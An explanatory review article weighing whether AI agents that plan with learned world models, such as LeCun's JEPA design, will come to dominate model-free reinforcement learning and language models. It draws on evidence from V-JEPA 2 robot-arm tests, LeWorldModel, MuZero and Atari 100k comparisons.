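# Will AI systems that plan with a learned world model become dominant? The evidence for them and for model-free reinforcement learning

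## What do model-based and model-free mean, and what would count as dominance?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program, the agent, learns how to act from the rewards that follow its actions. Its methods are broadly either model-based or model-free. A model-based agent has a model that predicts the results of its actions. A model-free agent has no such model and instead learns a rule for choosing actions by trial and error. In 2022 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, proposed a model-based design for general-purpose AI, centred on a learned "world model" that the system uses to plan its actions.

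Ivan Vendrov summarised the proposal that year in *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* and closed by asking how likely it was to become the "dominant / most economically important AI architecture". Vendrov listed trends for and against but gave no odds or evidence. The trends in favour of LeCun's design were the success of self-supervised learning (training a network to predict parts of its own data) and of single large predictive models. In Vendrov's view, model-based systems also already dominated two lucrative applications, self-driving cars and recommender systems. The trends against it were the success of model-free reinforcement learning in the video games StarCraft and Dota 2, and the slow progress of video-based and embodied agents, such as robots, compared with language models.

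These trends differ in kind. Self-supervised learning is a training method, cars and recommenders are markets, and the games are contests of skill. Someone could accept them all and still not know what would settle the question. A commenter on the post came closer to identifying that by asking whether model-free learning can succeed at all where an agent can't gather enormous amounts of data, for instance by playing against itself.

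### States, values and two equations

The state is the situation the agent is in, such as the position of the pieces on a chessboard. The agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, a number that measures how good the outcome was. (LeCun writes of costs to minimise, which is mathematically equivalent.) A policy is the rule that turns what the agent observes into an action. A chess policy needs only the current position, but a robot or a car rarely observes the whole state, so *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) defines a policy more generally, as a mapping from the history of observations and actions, together with the task, to a probability for each possible action.

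Reward concerns the immediate outcome. A value function estimates the total reward to expect from a state or an action over the long run. A shortcut that saves a minute and ends in a traffic jam has a good reward and a poor value. The Bellman equation ties the value of a state to the values of the states that can follow it:

V(s) = maxₐ Σ p(s′ | s, a) [ r + γ V(s′) ]

Here V(s) is the value of state s for an agent that acts as well as possible, and p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to the next state s′. The sum runs over every possible next state. The reward for the step is r, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that gives less weight to rewards further in the future. The value of a state is the value of its best action, which is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the possible outcomes.

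A world model is a learned approximation of p, and usually of r as well. Planning means choosing an action by comparing the predicted consequences of several candidates at decision time. An agent with a world model can do this by computing the right-hand side of the equation for each action. It can almost never do so exactly, since even backgammon has about 10²⁰ states, so practical planners look some steps ahead and estimate the value of the states they reach.

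Q-learning, a standard model-free method, never needs p. It keeps a number Q(s, a) for each action in each state and corrects that number after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The term in brackets is the error, which equals the reward received plus the discounted value of the best action in the state the agent reached, s′, minus the old estimate. The learning rate α sets how much of the error the agent corrects in each update. The real environment supplies s′, so the agent doesn't have to predict it, and when it acts it picks the action with the largest Q. Other model-free methods adjust the policy directly instead of learning a table of values, making actions more likely when high reward followed them.

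### One change, two agents

Suppose an agent starts at S and can go left to L, where the reward is 10, or right to R, where it is 4. The moves themselves earn no reward. After long practice, a planner and a Q-learner both go left every time. Then the reward at L drops to 0, and each agent experiences the drop once, on a run that starts at L instead of S.

The planner records the new payoff in its model. Back at S, it compares the payoffs of the two routes, 0 on the left and 4 on the right, and turns right at once. The Q-learner, with a learning rate of 0.5 and no discount (γ = 1), has updated only the value it stores for L. Its value for going left from S is still 10, because it updates that value only when it goes left from S.

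| Event | Value stored for L | Value stored for going left from S | Next choice at S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 10 | 10 | left |
| One run starting at L | 5 | 10 | left |
| First trip left | 2.5 | 7.5 | left |
| Second trip left | 1.25 | 5 | left |
| Third trip left | 0.625 | 3.125 | right |

On the first trip, the agent arrives at L, whose stored value is now 5, and lowers its estimate for going left from 10 to 7.5, halfway to that value. The next two trips lower the estimate to 5 and then to 3.125, so the agent makes three useless trips before the estimate falls below the 4 available at R.

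Part of that gap comes from the learning rates. The planner overwrote its old record, while the Q-learner corrected half the error. If the planner had also moved halfway, its model would have put L's payoff at 5, still above 4, and it would have made one useless trip. If the Q-learner had used a learning rate of 1, it would have made one useless trip, against none for the planner. A difference remains at equal learning rates because the planner can use its model to apply what it learned about L to a decision at S, without another visit.

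A planner's choices are only as good as its model, so adapting quickly can also hurt it. Suppose L still gives a reward of 10 and the single reading of 0 was a fault. The planner that overwrites its records turns right and keeps collecting 4, because it never returns to L to discover the error. The Q-learner's estimate for L never drops below 7.5, which is still more than 4, so it goes left again and finds the 10. Planning also doesn't remove the need for exploration. If R's reward rose to 20 while both agents were going left, neither would find out without some exploration.

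An agent can also combine the two approaches by learning a policy or a value function from imagined rollouts (sequences of steps played out in its world model). In the example, it would make the three useless trips inside the model and none in the world. Zhu distinguishes this from planning at the moment of decision, because the agent does its calculating beforehand and then acts directly from the learned policy. "Model-based" usually covers both uses of a world model, but LeCun's proposal centres on planning at the moment of decision.

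### Learning by prediction and learning by copying

Two other training methods come up often in this debate, and neither needs a reward. In one, self-supervised learning, a network learns to predict hidden or future parts of its data, such as the next word of a text or the next frame of a video. This requires no human labels, so the network can learn from vast amounts of text and video. But self-supervised learning does not by itself produce a world model that an agent can plan with. Zhu points out that a network trained on passive video averages over whatever the people in the video happened to do. Its forecast of the next frame does not specify which action would produce that frame. To predict what would happen if an agent turned left, the network also needs some data that records the actions taken.

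Imitation learning trains a policy to copy recorded human or expert actions. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, adjusts the network to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. An imitator trained on recordings from before L's payoff dropped would keep going left forever, because its training doesn't use reward. Zhu lists two further weaknesses. Small errors lead the agent into situations the recordings don't cover, where it makes more errors, and nothing in the method pushes it beyond the skill of the people it copies. Imitation matters to Vendrov's question because it is an alternative to planning that isn't reinforcement learning, so a self-driving car without a planner may not have learned by trial and error.

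### Three properties under one name

Vendrov's post lists a version of GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, "scaled up 10000x" as one of the rivals to LeCun's architecture, alongside model-free reinforcement learning. The post also uses GPT-3 as a prime example of how a good predictive model lets a system pick up new tasks from little data. Both remarks are fair because "model-based" combines three separate properties: the system learned by predicting, it consults a predictor when it decides, and its builders made it out of separate modules. LeCun's design, which has six modules in Meta's outline, *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), has all three properties, while other systems have only one.

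A language model can learn by prediction without having a separate world model or planning ahead. Zhu describes writing out an agent's experience as one sequence that starts with the task and then alternates between observations and actions. A network that learns to predict each next item learns a policy when that item is an action and a world model when it is an observation, using the same weights for both. It can then output an action without first writing out a predicted future.

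Fast-WAM is a similar case in robotics. It learns to predict video and actions together, but according to Zhu, it can act without generating future frames and performs competitively with systems that do generate them. Zhu infers that the benefit of world modelling may come from what the network learns during training. If that held widely, it would support training networks to predict but weaken the case for using those predictions to plan.

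Model predictive control, a long-established engineering method, uses a model that engineers write by hand, such as the equations of a chemical plant. At each step, the controller searches for the sequence of actions predicted to best meet its objective over a short horizon, carries out only the first action, and repeats the search with new measurements. This is planning in the full sense, and LeCun compares the actor in his own design to it. But because such a controller has no learned parts, its success in industry is weak evidence for an architecture with several learned modules, the hardest of which is the world model.

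An agent can have separate modules and still be model-free. A common example is the actor–critic agent, which has one network for the policy and another for the value function. The value network's estimates guide the policy network's training. Neither network predicts the next state, and the agent does not look ahead when it acts.

Shane Gu, a researcher at Google DeepMind, would dispute that last case. A slide in Gu (2026), *World of World Modeling*, a Stanford lecture, describes value functions as world models with a different time scale and representation. The claim has some merit for the systems Gu had in view, whose value functions take a goal as an input. Such a function estimates how well an action serves each of many different goals, so it holds a good deal of knowledge about the environment. An ordinary value function holds much less. The number 10 for going left from S contains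 no information about L, which is why the news from L did not change it. If every value function counted as a world model, Q-learning would be model-based and Vendrov's question would have no content.

Researchers use the term "world model" in different ways. Gu defines it as "the 'model' in model-based RL" and quotes the computer vision researcher Jitendra Malik, who complains that control theorists had a perfectly good name, "dynamics model", from 1960, and that the newer one has caused confusion about which definition people mean. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a narrow definition, a learned transition function with a reward predictor, with a broad one that includes general-purpose simulators for all kinds of reasoning. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) observes that a vision researcher may judge a world model by how realistic its frames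 look, while a reinforcement learning researcher judges it by whether an agent does better with it. It also separates predictors that are good for a single step from simulators that stay reliable over many steps. An agent needs such a simulator to compare whole sequences of actions.

For Vendrov's purposes, the useful definition of a world model is the narrow one, a learned predictor of what happens next given the current situation and a possible action. A video generator that takes no actions as input doesn't qualify. Of the three properties, consulting this predictor when choosing an action matters most, because it distinguishes LeCun's design from both of the rivals Vendrov named. Scaled-up language models are also trained by prediction, and many model-free agents also have separate modules. The modules may not stay separate even in LeCun's design, since Vendrov notes that the world model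 could start to learn an implicit policy if engineers train the whole system end to end.

### Three tests of dominance

A type of AI system could be dominant in one sense but not another, so it helps to separate three tests: economic weight, best performance on hard tasks, and adoption by leading developers. Vendrov's phrase uses "dominant" and "most economically important" as if they meant the same thing.

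Economic weight is the revenue that systems of a given design earn, or the money that depends on their decisions. It is hard to attribute either to the design itself. A robotaxi company's income depends on sensors, maps and support staff as well as on the software that chooses the next manoeuvre, and a recommender can contain a dozen learned predictors without comparing the consequences of different actions. Revenue should count towards LeCun's side only where a learned world model plays a real part in choosing actions.

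Performance means the best results on tasks that the field regards as hard. A fair comparison has to state how much experience and computing each agent used. In the example above, both agents end up turning right, but the planner learns to do so with less experience, which researchers call better sample efficiency. With a fast simulator and plenty of computing power, a model-free agent can easily make millions of useless trips, and a comparison of final skill alone may show no difference. On a physical robot, where every trip takes time and may break something, the same two methods could reach very different levels of skill.

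Adoption means what the leading developers build their main systems on. Vendrov argues that AI research is heavily path-dependent and that most plausible approaches go untried because nobody will take a large risk on them, so adoption is worth tracking separately. LeCun ran a laboratory with enormous resources when Vendrov wrote, which made his design more likely to be tried at scale whatever its merits. Zidan and colleagues see an emerging consensus in more recent investments, including LeCun's start-up Advanced Machine Intelligence, Google DeepMind's Genie models and Nvidia's Cosmos platform. These examples don't fully support that reading. Genie generates interactive environments and Cosmos is a platform for simulating physical ones, and a company can sell such a simulator or train on it without deploying an agent that plans with one. Investment in world models is therefore weaker evidence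 of adoption than a flagship product that uses one to plan.

The tests may well have different results in the same year. An approach could have economic weight because an older industry uses it, while the leading laboratories build on something else, or a planner could hold the record on robot tasks that earn almost nothing. "Dominant" also implies breadth. If agents of LeCun's type took over robotics and driving but language models still did most of the paid work in software, research and offices, the answer to Vendrov's question would be no, because LeCun's architecture would be important but not dominant.

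## How does LeCun's proposed architecture work, and how much of it has been built?

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) describes a complete agent but reports no experiments with one. Researchers have since built the agent's central component, a world model that predicts abstract representations instead of pixels, and used it to choose the movements of a real robot arm. But the tasks were short, and people still did much of the job of the architecture's least understood module, which is supposed to decide what the agent should try to achieve next.

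The design starts from a comparison with how people learn. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours of practice, while the driving systems of 2022 needed enormous amounts of expert data and millions of simulated trials and were still less reliable. LeCun explains the difference by saying that the teenager already has a model of how objects move, learned mostly by watching. Without first experiencing a skid, a learner with such a model can predict that a car will skid if it takes a bend too fast.

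### The modules

The perception module turns sensor readings into an estimate of the state of the world, ideally keeping only what matters for the task. The world model fills in what the sensors missed and predicts the states that would follow from a proposed series of actions.

The cost module assigns each state, real or predicted, a single number called the "energy", which the agent tries to keep low. One part of the module, the intrinsic cost, is hard-wired. It might rise when a robot overheats or runs low on power, and LeCun would also use it to build in drives such as curiosity. The other part, the critic, is a network trained to estimate future intrinsic cost, so it is a value function with the sign reversed. It learns from the short-term memory, which stores past states and their costs.

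The actor, which contains both a planner and a policy, proposes actions. The configurator adjusts all the other modules to the task, mainly by setting subgoals and changing how much each cost counts. LeCun's agent has only one world model, which the configurator reconfigures for each task. The agent can therefore use what it learns in one task in others, but it can plan only one task at a time.

Every module is differentiable, which means that a computer can calculate how a small change in the module's input would change its output. The actor can therefore work backwards from the predicted cost to find which way to adjust each action to lower that cost. An agent can't do this calculation on the real world, so without a model it has to rely on trial and error.

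### One decision in each mode

LeCun's agent can plan (Mode-2) or react (Mode-1). Suppose that it is driving towards a wet bend, and that its costs are 10 for a skid, 3 for a slight slide and 1 for each second lost. In planning mode, perception first estimates the car's speed, its distance from the bend and the condition of the road. The actor proposes holding the current speed. The world model predicts the result one step at a time, using each predicted state to work out the next:

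s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t])

Here s[t] is the state at step t and a[t] is the action taken there. The predicted sequence ends in a skid, so when the cost module adds up the energies of the predicted states, the plan gets a total of 10. The actor then revises the plan. Easing off a little loses one second and still ends in a slight slide, for a total of 4. Braking properly loses two seconds and the tyres keep their grip, for a total of 2. Braking almost to a halt would lose six seconds, so the actor settles on braking properly.

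As in model predictive control, the actor carries out only the first action or first few, then plans again from a new observation. But here the agent has learned the world model and part of the cost. The memory stores states and costs for training the critic, which can estimate costs beyond the last predicted step.

In reactive mode, perception produces the same estimate and the policy network turns it directly into "brake". This takes far less computing because the agent doesn't predict or compare anything. LeCun proposes training the policy on the planner's output, so that after planning its way round many bends, the agent can reproduce the chosen actions without planning. The policy can also give the planner an initial plan to improve.

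A policy trained this way is as rigid as the Q-learner that kept going left. If the road turned to ice, it would keep braking as it does on wet roads until it had new plans to copy. A mature agent of LeCun's type might also spend most of its time in reactive mode, so its behavior would be hard to distinguish from a model-free agent's.

### Predicting embeddings, and why training can collapse

LeCun expected the design and training of world models to be the main obstacle to progress in AI for decades. The proposed solution is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An embedding is a list of numbers that a network uses to represent its input. A JEPA takes two related inputs, such as a video clip x and its continuation y, and passes each through an encoder to get the embeddings s_x and s_y. A predictor then tries to work out s_y from s_x, and training reduces the distance D between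 the prediction and the actual embedding:

loss = D(s_y, Pred(s_x, z))

The extra input z, called a latent variable, represents whatever can't be predicted from the first clip. In LeCun's example, a car approaches a fork in the road. The embeddings might record the car's position and speed but omit the roadside trees, while z records whether the car goes left or right. The predictor can produce several possible futures by using different values of z. To turn a JEPA into a world model for planning, engineers also give the predictor the agent's action.

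Training can fail through collapse, in which both encoders output the same list of numbers for every input. The predictor then only has to repeat that list, and the loss falls to zero although the embeddings contain no information. A network that predicts the pixels themselves from a single clip can't collapse in this way, because the data fix the target. The latent variable z can cause a second failure. If z can hold as much information as s_y, the predictor can ignore the first clip and copy the answer from z, so LeCun wants to keep z small, sparse or noisy.

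Contrastive methods prevent collapse by also showing the network mismatched pairs, such as a clip with the wrong continuation, and training it to give them a high error. LeCun objects that the number of mismatched pairs required may grow exponentially with the size of the embedding. The alternative is to penalise uninformative embeddings. One such method, VICReg, makes each number in the embedding vary by at least a set amount across a batch of examples, which rules out a constant output. The network could still satisfy that rule by repeating one varying number throughout the embedding, so VICReg also penalises correlation between the numbers.

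### The dispute over predicting pixels

LeCun argues that no model can predict every pixel of a future video. The texture of a carpet, the leaves of a tree in the wind and the ripples on a pond are unpredictable in detail and mostly irrelevant to what an agent should do. Language models avoid the problem because their vocabulary is finite, so they can give each possible next word a probability. No comparable list exists for the next frame of a video. A JEPA's encoder can leave out unpredictable details, whereas a generative model, which produces the video itself, has to generate them.

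Unlike LeCun, OpenAI has suggested that building better video models could lead to a world model, according to Axios' *AI's next act* (2025). Some existing generative models support this view. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), a paper that develops the JEPA approach, lists several that simulate games such as Minecraft and Counter-Strike and help agents learn from less experience. A generator's mistakes are also easier to spot than a JEPA's. Anyone can see that a cup has vanished from a predicted frame, but if a JEPA's encoder never recorded the cup, its prediction error may still be tiny.

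LeCun's objection is strongest against models that output one definite future, because they blur the possibilities together. Many newer generators work in a compressed space and sample one plausible future at a time. The remaining disagreement is over whether that compressed space must keep enough detail to reconstruct the frame, and whether the extra computing is practical for an agent that has to compare hundreds of possible actions.

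### V-JEPA 2 on a real robot arm

The most direct test of both points is *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes et al., 2025), by LeCun's former colleagues at Meta. They hid parts of video clips and trained a network to predict the embeddings of the hidden parts, using more than a million hours of internet video and a million images. To prevent collapse, they took the target embeddings from a slowly updated copy of the encoder and blocked the training signal from changing that copy directly.

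The resulting encoder, with about a billion parameters, was good at predicting actions a short time ahead. On a test that asks what a person in a kitchen will do one second later, it scored 39.7 on a measure of how often the right action is among the top five guesses. The previous best model, which had eight times as many parameters, scored 27.6. Accuracy fell when the encoder predicted further ahead. Scaling up brought steady but small gains. For example, going from 2 million to 22 million videos added one percentage point to average accuracy on six classification tasks.

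This network could predict video but not the effects of a robot's own actions. The researchers therefore froze the encoder and trained a new predictor, with 300 million parameters, on less than 62 hours of recordings of a human-controlled Franka robot arm. They call the result V-JEPA 2-AC, for "action-conditioned". The recordings had no rewards, task descriptions or success labels, but they included the gripper's position in each frame, from which the researchers calculated the actions.

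The researchers gave the arm each task as a photograph of the desired result. The planner searched for the action whose predicted embedding was closest to the photograph's. It sampled 800 candidate actions at random, kept the best, sampled again around those, and repeated this for ten rounds. The arm then made the chosen movement, of at most about 13 centimetres, and the planner started again from a new camera image. In these tests the planner planned only one action ahead, which barely meets the definition of planning and leaves the world model's longer predictions untested.

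Assran and colleagues tested the system, without further training, in two laboratories that did not appear in its training data. They compared it with Octo, a model that learned by imitating recorded robot movements. In one laboratory, they also compared it with Nvidia's video generator Cosmos, using the same kind of search. The table gives success rates from ten trials per task in each laboratory.

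| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC, both labs | Octo, both labs | V-JEPA 2-AC, second lab | Cosmos, second lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% | 60% | 0% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| Move a held cup | 75% | 15% | – | – |
| Move a held box | 75% | 70% | – | – |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% | 80% | 0% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% | 50% | 0% |

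V-JEPA 2-AC had a large lead over Octo on most tasks that involve handling an object, even though Octo had started from over a million robot recordings and V-JEPA 2-AC learned from about 23,000. That supports LeCun's claim that watching video can replace much of the practice. But the figures are rough. The system did better at picking up and placing a box than at grasping one, even though picking up a box requires grasping it. Octo was also trained by imitation, so the experiment did not test planning against model-free reinforcement learning.

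The comparison with Cosmos bears on the dispute over whether world models should predict pixels. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each action. V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds and examined ten times as many candidates, so it was about 150 times faster per candidate. At 18 actions for each pick-and-place attempt, planning alone would take over an hour with Cosmos and about five minutes with V-JEPA 2-AC. Predicting embeddings explains only part of this gap. The Cosmos model had 7 billion parameters, and the researchers knew of no earlier attempt to control a robot with it, so nobody had had much chance to tune it for that. Even the faster system is much too slow for driving or catching a falling cup.

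The researchers also had to try several camera positions by hand before they found one that worked well. The model had to infer from the picture which way the arm would move, and the robot's base was often out of view.

### A simpler way to prevent collapse

V-JEPA 2's slowly updated copy works in practice, but Maes and colleagues point out that the technique doesn't in general minimise any well-defined objective, so its success is hard to explain. Randall Balestriero and LeCun proposed a replacement in *LeJEPA* (2025). They argued that embeddings should follow an isotropic Gaussian distribution, a bell curve with the same spread in every direction, because this minimises the expected error on later tasks that aren't yet specified.

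LeWorldModel applies the idea to a world model with actions. Its loss has two terms:

loss = ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖² + λ SIGReg(Z)

The first term is the squared distance between the predicted embedding of the next frame, ẑₜ₊₁, and the actual one, zₜ₊₁. SIGReg measures how far a batch of embeddings, Z, is from the Gaussian cloud, and λ sets the weight of this measure. Testing the shape of a cloud with hundreds of dimensions is difficult, so SIGReg projects the cloud onto 1,024 random lines and compares the spread of points along each line with a bell curve. A theorem guarantees that a cloud with the right shape along every possible line has the right shape overall. Collapsed embeddings would land on a single point of each line and incur a heavy penalty.

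With this loss, Maes and colleagues trained the encoder and predictor together from pixels, whereas most earlier JEPA world models used a pretrained encoder. The model has 15 million parameters and trains on one graphics processor in a few hours. It planned up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM, a world model with a large pretrained encoder, and performed competitively with it. On a task of pushing a block into position, its success rate was 18% higher than that of PLDM, the closest earlier method, whose loss has seven terms. The tasks were small simulations, such as moving between two rooms or rotating a two-jointed arm, so the result is evidence that JEPA training has become simpler and more reliable, but it is little evidence of how well robots would work in real homes.

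Preventing collapse also doesn't ensure that the embeddings record the right things. In 2022 Vlad Sobal, LeCun and colleagues trained JEPAs on videos of a dot moving over a noisy background. The models tracked the dot well when the noise changed at every step but failed when it stayed fixed. A fixed background differs between videos, so it counts as informative, and it is perfectly predictable within each one, so encoding it satisfies the training objective better than encoding the dot does. The same problem could affect robots, because their surroundings contain many things that never move.

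Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that LeCun's circle released preprints in late May 2026 that give a proof supporting the JEPA training target but also show that current models remain brittle. Both findings can hold because the proof concerns the ideal solution, and a network trained on limited data can fall well short of it.

### The parts still missing

V-JEPA 2-AC and LeWorldModel implement roughly the same half of LeCun's design.

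| Module | V-JEPA 2-AC | LeWorldModel |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Large video encoder, frozen | Small image encoder |
| World model | Predicts the next embedding from an action | Predicts the next embedding from an action |
| Actor, planning | Random search with refinement | Random search with refinement |
| Actor, reactive policy | None | None |
| Cost | Distance to a goal image | Distance to a goal image |
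| Critic | None | None |
| Memory | Recent frames at most | Recent frames at most |
| Configurator | None | None |

The lack of a configurator matters most. In the pick-and-place tests, Assran and colleagues gave the system three photographs, showing the object in the gripper, near its destination and in place. The system switched from one to the next after a fixed number of steps. People had therefore done the configurator's most important job, which is to break a task into subgoals. LeCun called this module the most mysterious in the proposal and left open how it could learn to do this.

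LeCun proposed handling long tasks through hierarchical planning with stacked JEPAs. A commuter can't predict every movement of the steering wheel but can predict reaching the station in about half an hour. The upper JEPA would plan in coarse steps like that, and each step would become a target for the level below, down to individual movements. Assran and colleagues report that in long plans prediction errors accumulate and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially. A hierarchy addresses both problems, but neither V-JEPA 2-AC nor LeWorldModel has one. In 2022 LeCun described hierarchical planning as largely unsolved, and the closest precedent he cited, the Director system, learned its hierarchy through reinforcement learning.

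Both systems also lack the latent variable, which LeCun included so that the predictor could represent several possible futures. Their predictors return a single next embedding for each action, so a planner driving in traffic couldn't account for the possibility that the car ahead might turn either way. A robot arm alone at a table can manage without this ability. LeCun regarded representing several futures as one of the hardest problems the design had to solve.

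### The case against language models, and AMI Labs

LeCun favors this architecture over language models. In 2022 he argued that making language models larger would not lead to human-level AI, because they require input as discrete tokens, which suits text but not video, and because they can't search over possible courses of action. He added that much of common sense comes from contact with the physical world and appears in no text.

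The argument about video is still open, but the one about reasoning has held up poorly. LeCun wrote that giving such a model a new goal while it is in use was "essentially impossible", but users now do this whenever they type a request to a coding agent. Even if the argument about video is right, it shows only that robots need something else, not that people should stop using language models for work in text and code.

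In a talk quoted by Tech Brew (2025), LeCun nevertheless made the stronger prediction that world models would be the dominant AI architecture "within three to five years", and that nobody in their right mind would then use language models of today's type. That means between late 2028 and late 2030. LeCun was still calling language models a dead end in July 2026, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026).

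LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to pursue his proposed architecture at Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, or AMI Labs, a Paris company with $1.03 billion in funding according to Tech Times. The company aims to build world models. In an interview quoted in *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (O'Brien, 2026), LeCun defines a world model as what allows an agent "to predict the consequences of its own actions". This narrow definition sets AMI apart from companies whose world models mainly generate scenery. The funding shows that investors take the design seriously, but the experimental evidence for it comes from outside AMI. V-JEPA 2 is Meta's work, and LeWorldModel came from universities and a Samsung laboratory, with LeCun listed under New York University.

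## When does learning a world model beat model-free learning in controlled tests?

V-JEPA 2 has not been tested against a model-free learner. Researchers have made such comparisons mostly in video games, board games and simulated robot tasks, where they can fix how much experience each agent gets. Learned models once gave agents a large advantage when experience was scarce. Model-free agents have since caught up on several of these tests, largely by training their networks to predict the future too. Planning still helps when the right choice depends on what happens several steps later and the model predicts those steps well, as in Go.

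### Three uses for a learned model

Richard Sutton's Dyna (1991), which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists as an influential early model-based method, uses a model to generate simulated experience. After each real step, a Dyna agent updates its Q-values and its model. It then picks situations it has already met, uses the model to predict the result of an action there, and applies the ordinary Q-learning update as if the prediction had happened. One real step can therefore lead to many updates.

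Dreamer agents train their policy entirely on rollouts simulated by a learned world model, which compresses each video frame into a compact state. DreamerV3, the 2023 version, starts from states in its stored experience and simulates 15 steps. It uses a value network to estimate the rewards beyond those steps, then makes the actions that led to higher total reward more likely. The policy does not look ahead when it acts in the real environment.

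DeepMind's MuZero (2019) searches ahead before each action. It also trains a policy to reproduce the results of its searches, much as LeCun later proposed for the reactive mode.

### How MuZero searches

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, gave MuZero three learned functions:

s⁰ = h(observations)

rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

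pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

The representation function h turns recent observations, such as the last 32 frames of an Atari game, into a hidden state s⁰. The dynamics function g takes a hidden state and a possible action and returns the predicted reward and the next hidden state. The prediction function f takes a hidden state and returns a probability for each action, p, and an estimate of future reward, v.

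The search builds a tree with the current situation at its root. It grows the tree through repeated simulations, each of which starts at the root and keeps taking the action with the highest score:

score(a) = Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the average value that earlier simulations found after action a, rescaled to between 0 and 1. P(a) is the probability the policy gives to a, N(a) is the number of simulations that have tried it, and N is the total for all actions available at that point. The constant c is about 1.25 in a short search.

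Suppose nine simulations have passed through a position with two moves. Move A has a probability of 0.8 under the policy and an average value of 0.5 over eight simulations. Move B has a probability of 0.2 and a value of 0.6 from a single simulation. The scores are about 0.83 for A and 0.98 for B, so the next simulation tries B, even though the policy gives A a higher probability.

When the simulation reaches an action not yet in the tree, MuZero applies g once to get the reward and the new hidden state, applies f to get that state's policy and value, and adds the state to the tree. It then works back along the path. For each action, it adds up the predicted rewards and the discounted value of the new state, and averages the total into that action's Q. If the total for B is 0.8, its Q rises from 0.6 to 0.7. After 50 simulations in Atari, or 800 in a board game, MuZero chooses its move according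 to how often the simulations visited each one.

To train the functions, MuZero takes a stretch of a recorded game and runs g forward for five steps with the actions the agent took. It adjusts all three functions so that the predicted rewards match the real ones, the predicted policy matches the one the search produced, and the predicted value matches the rewards that followed plus a later search estimate. The hidden state needn't contain enough detail to redraw the screen. LeCun also wants to leave out irrelevant detail, but a JEPA learns its embeddings without rewards. MuZero's method suits an agent that will only play one game, but a state shaped by that game's rewards may lack what another task needs.

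With this model MuZero matched AlphaZero, a predecessor that had the rules of Go, chess and shogi built in. In one of the cleanest comparisons available, Schrittwieser and colleagues kept MuZero's network size and amount of training but removed the search and trained the agent by Q-learning on the game Ms. Pac-Man. The Q-learning agent learned more slowly than MuZero and finished with a much lower score. The comparison isolates the effect of search-based training well, but only for one game.

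### Atari with two hours of practice

The standard test of sample efficiency is Atari 100k, which gives an agent 100,000 actions, about two hours of play, in each of 26 games. Researchers scale the scores so that random play is 0% and a human tester, who also practised for about two hours, is 100%.

Ordinary MuZero scored a median of only 23% here. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, attributed this partly to rewards providing too little signal to train a model. Their agent, EfficientZero, therefore also trains the dynamics function to predict the embedding of the next frame. Two other changes reduce errors in predicting when a reward will arrive and refresh value estimates from old play. EfficientZero reached a median of 109% and a mean of 194%, the first superhuman result on the benchmark. The best earlier agent, the model-free SPR, had a median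 of 42%.

The most important of the three changes, predicting embeddings, also came from SPR, and the explanatory essay *EfficientZero* summarises the whole agent as "MuZero plus SPR". When Ye and colleagues removed that change, the agent still planned, but its median score fell from 109% to 34%, below SPR's.

Two years later, *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) introduced BBF, a model-free agent that performed about as well. BBF combines Q-learning with a large network, reuses each piece of experience many times, and periodically resets part of the network to stop it from overfitting to its early experience. The table gives both agents' results as Schwarzer and colleagues calculated them. The interquartile mean is the average of the middle half of the results, which keeps a few very high scores from dominating.

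| Measure | EfficientZero (plans) | BBF (model-free) |
|---|---|---|
| Interquartile mean | 102% | 105% |
| Median | 112% | 92% |
| Mean | 195% | 225% |
| Games above human level | 14 of 26 | 12 of 26 |
| Training time per game | 8.5 hours | 10 hours |
| Hardware | 4 GPUs, about 512 processor cores | Half a GPU, 1 processor core |

The scores are effectively tied, especially since EfficientZero's come from three runs per game and BBF's from fifty. BBF clearly needed less computation. It also trains on SPR's prediction task, and it performed substantially worse without it. Both agents therefore learn to predict future embeddings, but only EfficientZero plans with its predictions. Learning to predict seems to matter more than planning on this benchmark, though the agents differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove it.

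Planners later regained the lead. EfficientZero V2 adapts the search to continuous actions, such as how far to turn a joint, by sampling a limited set of candidate actions. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) reports that EfficientZero V2 still held the record on Atari 100k.

In a November 2026 paper, *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox trained five model-free BBF networks together and averaged their value estimates. This raised the interquartile mean from 84% to 96% but used about eight times as much compute. Both figures come from a setting that updates the network a quarter as often as BBF's best one, and 96% is still below the 105% that BBF had already reached. Making a single BBF network five times larger lowered its score to 72%.

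### Atari with almost unlimited practice

MuZero set its Atari record with 20 billion frames per game, 50,000 times the Atari 100k allowance. Its median score over 57 games was 2,041%, against 1,921% for R2D2, the best model-free agent of the time, which used 37.5 billion frames. MuZero did better in 42 of the 57 games. With 200 million frames, a version of MuZero that re-ran its search on old games had a median of 731%, against 431% for the best model-free agent in Schrittwieser and colleagues' comparison. Planning therefore helped at both budgets, with a much larger relative lead at the smaller one.

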